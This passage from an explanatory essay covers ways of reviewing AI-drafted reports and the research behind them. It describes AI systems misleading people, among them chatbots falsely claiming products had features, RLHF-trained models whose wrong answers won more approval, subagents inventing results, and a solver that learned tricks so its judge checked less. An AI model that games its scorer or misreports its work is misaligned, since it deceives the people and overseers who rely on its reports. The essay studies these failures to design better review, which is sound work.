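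Such forecasts cost little compared with the replications. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) gave 162 researchers $50 each to trade on whether 41 studies would replicate, or about $200 per study, not counting the cost of running the market. Of the 12 studies with the highest prices, 10 replicated, compared with 4 of the 12 with the lowest. The market was clearly informative, but an office that used it to reject the 12 lowest-priced studies would have lost four findings that replicated.

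An office may not need a market. In the data that Gordon and colleagues pooled, survey answers correlated with outcomes almost as well as market prices did (0.56 against 0.58), and collecting probabilities by email is simpler than running an exchange. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) recommends a statistical measure called predictive power as a low-cost alternative to the markets, which it also finds too optimistic. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), markets that combined human and AI traders had the lowest error in sociology and political science, while people alone did best in psychology. Each field had only about five studies, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

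More recent results are less encouraging. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) announced the findings of SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers examined the social and behavioural sciences. One of its papers, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), found that 151 of 274 claims replicated (55%). The Center for Open Science calls the relationship between these results and the predictions of experts and machines modest. All of the original studies in these projects appeared before 2019, so nobody knows whether forecasters would do as well with papers that an AI system had drafted to look replicable.

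Replication can also confirm an unsound conclusion. If six more schools repeated the tutor pilot in the same way, the volunteers would probably improve more than their classmates again, because the same sort of parents would sign up. The council has to specify in its prediction that schools will choose at random which children get the tutor. Otherwise the prediction could come true even if the tutor does nothing.

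### Rating advice after seeing where it leads

Developers of AI systems can also delay the rating of an answer until the rater has seen its result. Ordinarily, people or a model standing in for them rate answers as soon as they have read them, which rewards answers that raise false hopes. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows the rater a simulated consequence of the answer before the rating.

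In their main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper who is choosing between three products. The chatbot can see a table of features that the shopper can't. The shopper has one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and may prefer the cheapest product that meets it. Training data came from four steps:

1. The shopper questions the chatbots of two shops.
2. The shopper decides what to buy, if anything.
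3. A language model simulates the outcome, revealing whether the product meets the requirement.
4. The shopper chooses the shop with the better service, and training favours the answers that its chatbot gave.

Ordinary training leaves out the third step. A language model played the shopper throughout training, with no human raters. Liang and colleagues found that the model's choices matched the majority view of 30 people in each of ten scenarios. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though, and judging a television purchase against one fixed requirement is easier than judging a report.

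The researchers scored each purchase by its real value to the shopper. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. The score for a suitable product was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the shopper paid. One small model that learned from immediate ratings began claiming that products had features they lacked. Shoppers' satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average real value of their purchases fell to −0.71. When the model learned from hindsight ratings instead, satisfaction was 0.41 and average real value was 0.18.

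Then 200 people tried chatbots trained in the two ways, using a different small model.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first row is good evidence for scoring by outcomes. People who had seen only the conversation rated the misleading chatbot as highly as the more truthful one. Their ratings of the two differed only after they learned what they had bought.

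The simulated outcome doesn't have to be perfect. It depends on the product, not on what the chatbot said about it, so the chatbot gains nothing by describing the product falsely. Real value still reached 0.12 when the chatbot's own underlying model simulated the outcomes, even though its simulations were less accurate.

But the simulator could consult the table of features, and no table records whether a reading tutor works. A simulator of the council's decision would have to guess, possibly from the same encouraging literature that the drafter cited. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated chains of consequences would need a more elaborate simulation.

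They also report a failure that could occur in document review. A chatbot trained with hindsight told a shopper that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, when a $770 one had them too. The shopper bought the $950 machine, found that its racks were adjustable, and had no reason to complain. The error in the tutor report could go unnoticed in the same way. If nobody gives the children another comprehension test, good reading speeds will make the report look right.

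### Delay

Outcomes can take years to measure. Li and Agha counted papers for five years after each grant. The council would wait nearly two years to learn whether the tutor's gains last, and by then the project office may have closed or moved to a newer AI model. Holding back part of the fee until then gives the drafter a stake in the result, but a small charity may not be able to wait for its money. The office can also ask for some predictions that can be checked within months, such as how many children will still be using the tutor at Christmas, or use a deep audit as an early substitute for the outcome.

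Another option is to score forecasters against one another until outcomes are known. The survey in *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* paid participants by a *surrogate scoring rule*, which uses peer assessment to estimate the score each person would get from a proper scoring rule. This could shorten the wait considerably, but it is a risky way to judge persuasive documents. If a report fools most of the reviewers in the same way, the one who saw through it may look like a bad forecaster.

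### Luck

A project's outcome is not a reliable sign of whether the project was sound. Suppose every project has a 60% chance of success, and that one reviewer always reports 0.6 while an overconfident colleague always reports 0.9. After one project, the overconfident reviewer has a 60% chance of having the better score. That chance falls to about 17% after ten projects and under 2% after forty. A reviewer who handles four reports a year would take ten years to reach forty.

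Asking for several predictions per document speeds this up, but by less than the number of predictions suggests, because one bad term at a school could make them all wrong. The office should also compare reviewers on the same documents or assign documents at random. This is because the *p*(1 − *p*) part of the expected score depends on the project rather than the reviewer, so someone who reviews only projects that are almost certain to succeed will get excellent scores without any special skill.

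More forecasts don't help much with rare disasters. Suppose a safety argument puts the yearly chance of a serious accident at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 100. There is still a 90% chance that ten years will pass without an accident, and the argument will look correct the whole time. Scoring by outcomes is therefore a poor way to judge the documents where an error would do the most harm, unless they also predict smaller, more frequent events, such as near misses.

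### Outcomes that someone can arrange

Persuasion can't change an outcome directly, but a drafter can choose which outcome counts and sometimes influence it. The easiest trick is to predict something that would happen anyway. Attendance at the six schools rises every spring, so a forecast that it will rise next spring will almost certainly be right. An AI drafter could produce hundreds of such safe predictions in a few minutes. The office should write the predictions itself, or at least ask what would happen without the project and score only the difference.

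The drafter may also try to influence the measurement, as the Kenyan teachers did with the rewarded exams. Someone outside the project should run the council's reading test. A second test that the project office doesn't know about would show whether the children had learned to read faster or only to pass the first one. A reviewer who gave the tutor a 90% chance will also want it to succeed, so they shouldn't advise the schools that use it.

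Rewarding an AI system for real outcomes can teach it to influence those outcomes to increase its reward, a problem the MONA method avoids by withholding such rewards. Hindsight simulation is partly protected because the chatbot cannot control the simulated outcome, but a drafter rewarded for next July's test scores lacks this protection.

### Documents that never get a chance

If the council rejects the tutor, nobody will find out whether it would have worked. The NIH studies have the same gap. Li and Agha used only funded grants, so they couldn't directly test whether panels turn away promising work. They found that the few grants the NIH had funded despite scores worse than 50 did better than their scores predicted. But NIH staff had picked these grants as exceptions, so we can't learn much from them about ordinary rejected proposals.

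Missing outcomes also give reviewers a reason to be dishonest. Suppose the council rejects any project with a forecast below 0.5, and a reviewer believes the tutor has a 60% chance of success. An honest forecast of 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.24. A forecast of 0.4 gets the project rejected, so there is no outcome to score and the reviewer receives no penalty. A cautious reviewer could protect a good record by blocking every uncertain project.

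The remedy is to give every document some chance of acceptance, *q*, and to divide the reviewer's score by *q* whenever the outcome becomes known, as in the correction for random audits. If rejected projects had a 10% chance of acceptance, the forecast of 0.4 would have an expected penalty of 0.28, and the reviewer would again do best by forecasting honestly.

Traders in Holzmeister and colleagues' market knew that the researchers would replicate the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the other 17. Without the draw, people would have had no reason to trade on studies whose prices seemed likely to end up in the middle. The researchers multiplied the payoffs on the two random studies by 8.5, the inverse of their chance of selection.

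Few councils would fund projects they expect to fail, so a more realistic version accepts the clearly good documents, rejects the clearly bad ones and draws lots among the rest. The office then learns how projects just below the usual line turn out, but learns nothing about the clear rejections. Fang and colleagues favour a lottery for a different reason. They argue that panels can barely rank proposals within the best fifth, so the NIH could save effort by identifying that fifth and funding some of it at random. They note that New Zealand's Health Research Council had already adopted a lottery for its Explorer Grants.

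A lottery is reasonable when a mistake would do little harm. The council could try the tutor in a few more schools, for example, but no regulator should approve a doubtful safety case by lottery to see what happens. When acceptance would be dangerous, the office can ask for a small trial or settle for an audit.

### Answering for the method or for the result

Reviewers who must answer for results may become defensive. They can't control luck, and they may cling to an early verdict because changing it would look like admitting a mistake. Psychologists call answering for results *outcome accountability* and contrast it with *process accountability*, under which people have to explain how they reached a decision. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experiments and concluded that people tend to weigh evidence more evenly when they expect to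 justify their process than when they expect to answer only for the result.

Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) found a different pattern over a longer period in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning, or both. The accuracy group made better forecasts than the reasoning group, and the gap grew with time, but the reasoning group was better at sharing useful knowledge. The group accountable for both had some of each benefit.

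Most reviewers get few results, and get them late, unlike the tournament's participants, who could learn from a steady supply. An office should probably start by holding reviewers accountable for their process, then give outcomes more weight as they accumulate. Next to the probability, the reviewer would record which sources they opened and which records they requested. If the tutor's gains then fade, the council can tell whether the reviewer misjudged the national evaluation or never opened it.

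## Whether sound parts make a sound document

People who check claims expect an unsound document to contain a faulty step that a patient reviewer can find, but people who prefer to rely on deep audits or later outcomes think a document can pass every such check and still mislead its reader.

The claim-checkers are right about formal proofs, because no further fact can overturn a theorem whose assumptions are true and whose steps are all valid. But the evidence in a report only makes a conclusion more likely, and one more fact can make it unlikely again.

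### A report with nothing false in it

Suppose the project office removes the invented paper, the line about the national evaluation and the claim that the tutor makes children keener on school. This is what remains:

> Pupils at six primary schools used the tutor for one term. Children whose parents signed them up for the tutor gained 9 points on the reading-speed test, while their classmates gained 4. Attendance at the six schools rose during the term. We recommend that the council extend the tutor to all 60 of its schools.

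Every factual statement here would check out against the records. A careful reviewer might still object that parents chose which children took part, since the report states this. But nothing in the report would lead the reviewer to the missing comprehension test or the national evaluation.

Automated claim checkers have the same gap. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) counts a claim as supported if all its subclaims are, so a fact the drafter left out can't affect the result. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) proposes a score for the completeness of a list of claims, but it measures whether the list covers the text, so a list could get full marks even if the report left out half the evidence.

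Other researchers compare the text with outside material. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a system that uses an article's wider context to state the missing fact. This could work well for news, where several outlets cover the same event. But nobody else covered the tutor pilot, so the missing result exists only in the project's files.

Checking each claim separately can miss omissions. The best reply from those who favour this method is to require the drafter to state that nothing is missing, which a fixed template can do. The reviewer still needs the records to discover an omission, but once the reviewer finds one, the office can penalise the drafter for lying.

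### True statements in a misleading order

A drafter can also mislead by arrangement. For example, a report might say, "The schools introduced the tutor in January. By March, attendance had risen." Both sentences are true, but the reader wrongly infers that the tutor caused the rise. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, cites an observation by Chan and colleagues that a logically sound claim can mislead because readers infer more than the premises support. None of the work it surveys offers a criterion for when splitting a claim into small facts preserves its truth.

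The problem is smaller for arithmetic claims. The survey describes VeriFin, a program that checks financial claims against filed data. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while competing programs accepted between 6 and 92.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether automated checkers detect when events are told in a misleading order. Their benchmark, MontageLie, has 1,303 texts from television transcripts and books, each with an accurate summary. A language model split each summary into events and retold them in a shuffled order, as if they had happened that way. In one example, a man was violent before his girlfriend left him and went out with someone else. The retelling puts her outing first, so it seems to have provoked his violence.

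Each checker scored the summaries against the full text. The table gives the percentage chance that a randomly chosen accurate summary scored higher than a randomly chosen misleading one. Guessing would give 50. In the heavily shuffled versions, 80% to 90% of event pairs are in the wrong order, compared with 5% to 15% in the lightly shuffled ones.

| Checker | What it examines | Heavily shuffled | Lightly shuffled | Average of four levels |
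|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore | Single facts | 51 | 50 | 50 |
| AlignScore | Single sentences | 57 | 56 | 57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | The whole text | 69 | 59 | 64 |
| DoveScore | Single facts and their order | 69 | 58 | 65 |

FactScore also ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the same model did about 14 points worse when it checked one fact at a time. Zheng and colleagues designed DoveScore to fix this. It multiplies the share of events that are correct by an order score, which is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. If every event is correct but 40% of the pairs are reversed, the score is 0.6 instead of 1. DoveScore barely beat reading the whole text, and 65 is still a poor result.

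A claim-checker could object that these retellings do contain false claims about the order of events, and that the splitter loses them. This seems right, and suggests that a better list of claims might be enough. The splitter that Magomere and colleagues built identifies relations such as cause and time before it writes out the claims. But it works on one sentence at a time, with two sentences of context on either side, so it would probably miss a suggestion that a drafter builds up over several paragraphs.

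MontageLie tested only programs, most of them running on small or older models, and its stories are not much like reports. However, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that 14 language models often accepted conclusions that a set of true statements did not establish, even after a majority vote. It also found that checking for direct support improved the models' decisions.

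### Twenty steps at 97%

Small uncertainties can also add up to a large one. Suppose the project office plans to have the tutor running in all 60 schools by September, which requires 20 things to go right. The supplier has to deliver on time, the schools' internet connections have to cope, and so on. The plan describes each of these as very likely, and each does have a 97% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all 20 go right is

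0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54.

A reviewer could confirm every statement in the plan and still approve a timetable that is little better than a coin toss.

The plan's chance of success depends heavily on how often its steps fail together. It is 97% if the same rare event would cause all 20 failures, but only 40% (1 − 20 × 0.03) if no two failures ever happen together. A reviewer should therefore ask what could make several steps fail at once.

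Multiplying the probabilities is easy, but estimating them precisely enough is hard. Over 20 steps, each step needs a probability of about 99.5% for a 90% chance overall. At 97% per step, the overall chance falls to 54%, and few people can reliably tell a 97% step from a 99.5% one.

### An argument that nobody can fault

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a harder version of this problem, which they found while testing debate with human debaters and judges. In their format, each debater supports an answer with several claims. The debaters pick one claim to dispute, break it into smaller claims, and continue until they reach one the judge can decide.

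Under the original debate rules, a dishonest debater could mislead with claims that were each correct, because the opponent had to dispute a single claim. Barnes and Christiano fixed this by also letting the opponent dispute which answer the claims supported when taken together. A review office could likewise end its checklist by asking whether a document's claims, taken together, support its conclusion.

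They had no fix for what they call *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument out of plausible claims without knowing which are true. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, so some step must be faulty, but neither knows which one. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest critic could say the same about a long, sound argument, and the judge would struggle to tell the two situations apart.

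Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has found. The honest debater uses a mathematical test to show that such factors exist. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one claim is false, but anyone who could reliably identify it could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor.

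Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would cause trouble in practice. The honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking the test, so failing to find an error in the dishonest argument means little. In arguments about physics, they found nothing similar for the honest debater to point to. Two honest arguments on physics questions had about 30 claims each when less than half written out. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident of a claim.

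Barnes and Christiano's account partly supports the claim-checkers, because an accurate check of every step would find the faulty one. But if one step in 200 is faulty, a reviewer who has time to check only 12 at random has a 6% chance of checking the faulty one. Ranking the steps by importance doesn't help when the conclusion needs all of them. Barnes and Christiano give examples rather than detection rates, so it is unclear how often a reviewer would wrongly accept such an argument.

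### Making the drafter find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to find the faulty step:

1. The *prover* breaks the conclusion into smaller claims.
2. The *estimator* gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a claim whose probability looks wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
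4. They repeat this on the chosen claim until they reach something that a human can judge.

If neither the prover nor the estimator can locate an error, the estimator wins. Suppose the prover makes 20 claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 95% probability. That is the right probability for someone who can't locate the error, so the prover gains nothing by disputing any of the estimates. The argument fails because its conclusion needs all 20 claims to be true.

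An estimator can also defeat some sound arguments in the same way, by doubting every claim slightly. The protocol therefore works only for *stable* arguments, in which small changes to the claims' probabilities do not greatly affect the conclusion. The table compares a chain of 20 independent claims with an argument that has three independent lines of evidence, any one of which would be enough.

| Probability of each claim | Chain of 20 holds | At least one of three lines holds |
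|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 82% | over 99.99% |
| 97% | 54% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 12% | 99.9% |

If every claim in the chain is true and the estimator gives each 97%, the prover has to convince a human judge that one of them should get 100%. Human judgement is rarely that precise. The three-line argument remains credible even with much larger doubts about each line.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win, and that an honest estimator using a comparable amount of computation can win on average against a dishonest prover. The estimator's guarantee holds even for unstable arguments, so when the protocol fails, it rejects a sound argument rather than accepting an unsound one.

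These are theorems about idealised debaters, and people or current AI systems might play the roles badly. An earlier version had an error in the main theorem because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. The corrected version limits changes in each claim's overall probability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a newer protocol and reports worst-case guarantees for it.

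A review office could use the basic idea without the full protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare it to reviewing computer code, where guessing which parts are likely to contain bugs and asking for tests is often easier than finding a bug. A reviewer could likewise mark the doubtful steps in a report and ask the drafter to support them. The drawback is that the office will turn away some honest drafters whose conclusions require a long chain of reasoning.

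### Two papers that the experts rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, show what experts object to when an AI-written paper mostly reports its results accurately. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 in model credit. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

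Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs and code and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. Subagents had invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. The experts objected mainly to the choice of experiments and the conclusions the agents drew from them.

One agent had to design an alarm that would go off when a type of prediction model becomes less accurate on new data. It tried several signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent tried don't work. But he called the general conclusion "a huge leap" and compared it to proof by example.

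The other agent studied whether changes to a language model's weights could control its personality traits. David Africa complained in a review that the five main traits, such as "formal" and "cheerful", appeared hand-picked. The agent had also trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words. Africa called this potentially circular, because such training could raise the count without giving much control over the trait.

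Both reviewers also noticed missing comparisons. Nguyen wanted tests on more real data and asked why the agent had written its own version of a rival method when the original code was public. Africa wanted a comparison with a model trained on general instructions.

Checking claims one at a time would have confirmed that the signals failed and that the word counts went up. It would not have revealed the missing comparisons, because noticing them takes knowledge of what a good study in the field includes. It might have caught the leap to a general conclusion, because the paper states that conclusion and a reviewer could ask whether the evidence supports it. Nguyen also found that the paper's main text and appendix described the same alarm differently, a flaw that claim-checking is well suited to catch.

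The experts did not need a deep audit to find these faults. AI reviewers that saw only the finished papers named many of the same faults, but listed them among numerous minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. So part of the experts' advantage was knowing which faults were fatal. The agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether those reviewers would have recognised a good one.

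Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They also found the writing dense and unclear, so a more persuasive paper with the same faults in substance might have fared better. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar problems, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

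### Who can find what is missing

An opponent who has only the document has a fair chance of noticing a misleading order or a long chain of uncertain steps, because both are visible in the text. Noticing an omission usually requires information from outside the document.

| Protocol | When it can reveal an omission | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Checking claims against sources | When the drafter has to state that nothing is missing | Someone has to search the records to test that statement |
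| Auditing a random few in depth | When the auditor chooses which records to open | Most documents never get an audit |
| Appointing an opponent | When the opponent can search the records | Drafters have to open their files, and some complaints of omission will be wrong |
| Hiding style, author and result | When a template or a dated plan lists every outcome | The office has to foresee what matters, often before the work begins |
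| Keeping the drafter away from the scoring | When someone else selects and summarises the evidence | That person has to work through the records of every project |
| Scoring by later outcomes | When the omission affects an outcome that the office measures | The answer comes late and may not show what was missing |

A document can therefore be unsound even if all its listed claims pass, contrary to what the claim-checkers expect. Their view is more defensible if the list includes claims that the drafter only implied, such as "nothing relevant is missing" and "these steps are jointly likely enough". But somebody has to think of adding them, and testing them takes records or expertise that the document may not supply. For most documents, the best compromise seems to be review by an opponent with access to the records, plus deep audits of a random few to find out what the opponents miss.

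### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could test this directly. They would need perhaps 60 finished projects with surviving records and reports that a deep audit has found sound. They would then prepare three versions of each report:

- the sound report, unchanged
- a version with one false claim, such as a misreported source
- a version in which every statement is true, but an omission, a misleading order or a long chain of uncertain steps defeats the conclusion.

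An editor would polish all three equally. Independent experts would then confirm that the planted flaws were still present and that each flaw was fatal.

The researchers would randomly assign reviewers to one of four protocols: ordinary reading, claim-checking, a critique from an opponent who sees only the report, or one from an opponent who can also search the records. Every reviewer would have the same amount of time and see only one version of any report. Reviews of the sound versions would provide the false alarm rate, which the *BMJ* trial couldn't measure. Deep audits cost too much for a full fifth group, but auditors could examine a random sample of the same reports.

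If advocates of claim-checking are right, it should improve on ordinary reading about as much for documents that mislead as a whole as for documents that contain false claims. If it helps only with false claims, their opponents are right.

If detection rates are around 40%, the researchers would need about 190 reviews of each version under each protocol to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference between those two improvements. That is roughly 2,300 reviews, or 380 reviewers writing six reports each. They would need more if reviewers differ a lot in skill, but the *BMJ* has randomised 607 reviewers. Comparing the two groups that have opponents would also show how much of an opponent's value comes from access to the records.

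## Whether drafters learn to beat the review

The reviewers in that experiment would look for flaws that researchers had planted. Real drafters respond to scores, so the flaws that reach a review office next year may differ from the ones its reviewers catch today. The detection rate could then fall even if the reviewers work as before.

People who trust a protocol because it did well in a trial assume that drafters won't get much better at beating it. Sceptics think that any score becomes less reliable once someone uses it to choose or train drafters. AI researchers use the term *reward hacking* for when a system raises its score without doing better at what the score is meant to measure. This can happen without any intention to deceive, or even any learning.

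### Keeping the best of twenty drafts

Suppose the tutor project's office asks an AI system for several drafts of its report, scores each one with a copy of the council's AI reviewer, and submits the draft with the highest score. Of every 100 drafts, 70 are sound and score 70 points each. Another 25 have a flaw that the reviewer notices, and score 40 each. The last 5 have a flaw that the reviewer misses, such as leaving out the comprehension test. They score 80 each, because the report looks stronger without that test's bad result.

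This reviewer catches 25 of the 30 unsound drafts (83%) and raises no false alarms. The table shows what the office ends up submitting.

| Drafts written | Average score of the winner | Winner is sound | Winner has a flaw the reviewer notices | Winner has a flaw the reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 3 | 71 | 84% | 2% | 14% |
| 10 | 74 | 60% | under 0.1% | 40% |
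| 20 | 76 | 36% | under 0.1% | 64% |
| 50 | 79 | 8% | under 0.1% | 92% |

With *N* drafts, the last column is 1 − 0.95ᴺ, because a single draft with a missed flaw is enough to win.

Choosing among three drafts helps because it weeds out obvious failures. Beyond three, the score keeps rising while the submitted reports get worse. The reviewer's detection rate for unsound submissions drops from 83% to about 10% with three drafts, and to almost nothing with ten. The project office may sincerely believe that it is just picking its best draft. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise warns that when an AI system keeps the highest-scored of many answers and the scorer is flawed, generating more answers makes it easier to find one that exploits the scorer's errors.

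Selection can only choose among drafts that the system already writes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the system produces it and on the number of draws. If one draft in 100,000 had a flaw that the reviewer misses, the best of 20 drafts would have such a flaw at most once in 5,000 tries.

The damage also depends on the missed flaws scoring higher than sound work. Suppose the reviewer only passes or fails each draft, and the office submits one of the passing drafts at random. By a formula in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), the share of passing drafts that are sound is

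*p*(1 − β) / (*p*(1 − β) + (1 − *p*)α),

where *p* is the share of all drafts that are sound, α is the share of unsound drafts that pass, and β is the share of sound drafts that fail. Here that comes to 0.70 / 0.75, or 93%, however many drafts the office writes. A coarse verdict therefore gives selection less to work with than a fine score does.

But a coarse verdict is little help if the tutor doesn't work. No sound draft could then recommend it, so *p* is zero among drafts that recommend it. If each such draft has a one-in-six chance of passing, like the unsound drafts above, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 20 will pass.

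A drafter without a copy of the reviewer can still find what scores well by submitting often, and then reuse it, but this is slower than testing drafts on a copy. Clients do something similar when they hire the consultancies whose reports usually get approved.

### Training on approval

Training can change what a drafter writes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model to raise its predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate.

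The study used two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Nobody told the evaluators whether an output came from before or after the training.

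The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model that imitated human judgments of this type of answer and once with a general one based on votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
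|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate in any of the three cases. The last two columns compare the same problems before and after training, counting only those the model got wrong both times. The evaluators don't seem to have become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flaws in the reward had made wrong outputs more misleading.

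### The dispute over the missing text

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of the original paper's result may come from bugs. They read the code and found that the reward models for the question-answering task were not given the passage. Without the passage, a reward model can't determine which answer is right, so it can only reward arguments that sound right.

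The model in training had a similar problem because the training code cut off the passage after its opening. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. A model that can't find the right answer can raise its reward only by arguing better for a guess. On the programming task, the training code cut short about 35% of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that evaluators found hard to read.

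Chandna and colleagues then reran the question-answering experiment with the general reward model. With the original code, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. Wen and colleagues had reported the same pattern, with accuracy falling from about 52% to about 50%. For the corrected run, Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

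A third run kept the new model and prompts but restored the missing text. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The choice of model or prompt must therefore have mattered too. The critics' summary attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, which is a stronger claim than this run supports.

The critique also covers only one of the three experiments, and the critics did not repeat the human evaluations. They agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They call this "clearly true" in theory and say it has happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users. They doubt that this paper shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary training, where developers use ratings from paid annotators.

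The critics posted their findings on LessWrong in December 2025 and presented them in 2026 at ICLR, the machine learning conference that had published the original paper the year before. Wen's team replied in the first version. They said they had meant the reward models to be flawed, to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text, and had never prompted the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so. They also said many developers cut long texts in training. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions none of this. Neither team seems to have changed its mind, and nobody appears to have repeated the human evaluations with a corrected model.

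The critics didn't test whether people approved more wrong outputs from these particular models, so that finding still seems to hold. But the question-answering results are now weak evidence about ordinary training. The programming result has fewer problems, though nobody has rerun it either. The shopping chatbots trained on immediate ratings are separate evidence that training on approval can produce models that mislead people, although a language model supplied those ratings.

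The missing text may be the most useful part of the dispute for a review office, because many reviewers, like those reward models, score documents without seeing the sources. The council's reviewer sees two pages and none of the project's files, so a drafter trained on that reviewer's scores is rewarded only for sounding accurate about the files. The corrected run suggests that the same type of training can make a drafter more accurate if the scorer sees the sources and the drafter has enough information to get the answer right.

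### Training against a critic

Giving the scorer all the relevant text isn't always enough. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study from August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems that its judge could read in full. The judge, a weaker AI model that stayed the same throughout, gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of verdicts that accepted its answer.

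Under this arrangement, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned persuasive tricks unrelated to mathematics, and one of them appeared in about 90% of its solutions before training was a third complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Since the judge had not changed, the solutions must have led it to check less. The journal reviewers who found half as many errors when they liked a paper's result may have reacted similarly.

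The researchers then added a critic, which read the solution and argued against it before the judge decided. The same model played solver and critic, and the critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's. Unlike the critics in the earlier section, this one was trained for the contest and improved along with the solver. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

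Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when the researchers trained the solver on the right answers. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost to the judge's mistakes. The two-point gain is modest, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy didn't collapse after the peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, and so won't know when to stop training.

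The study has serious limits as a guide to reviewing documents. It covers only mathematics with checkable final answers, and a weak judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones in subjects without such answers. The judge was also an AI model similar to the solver, so human reviewers might fall for different tricks.

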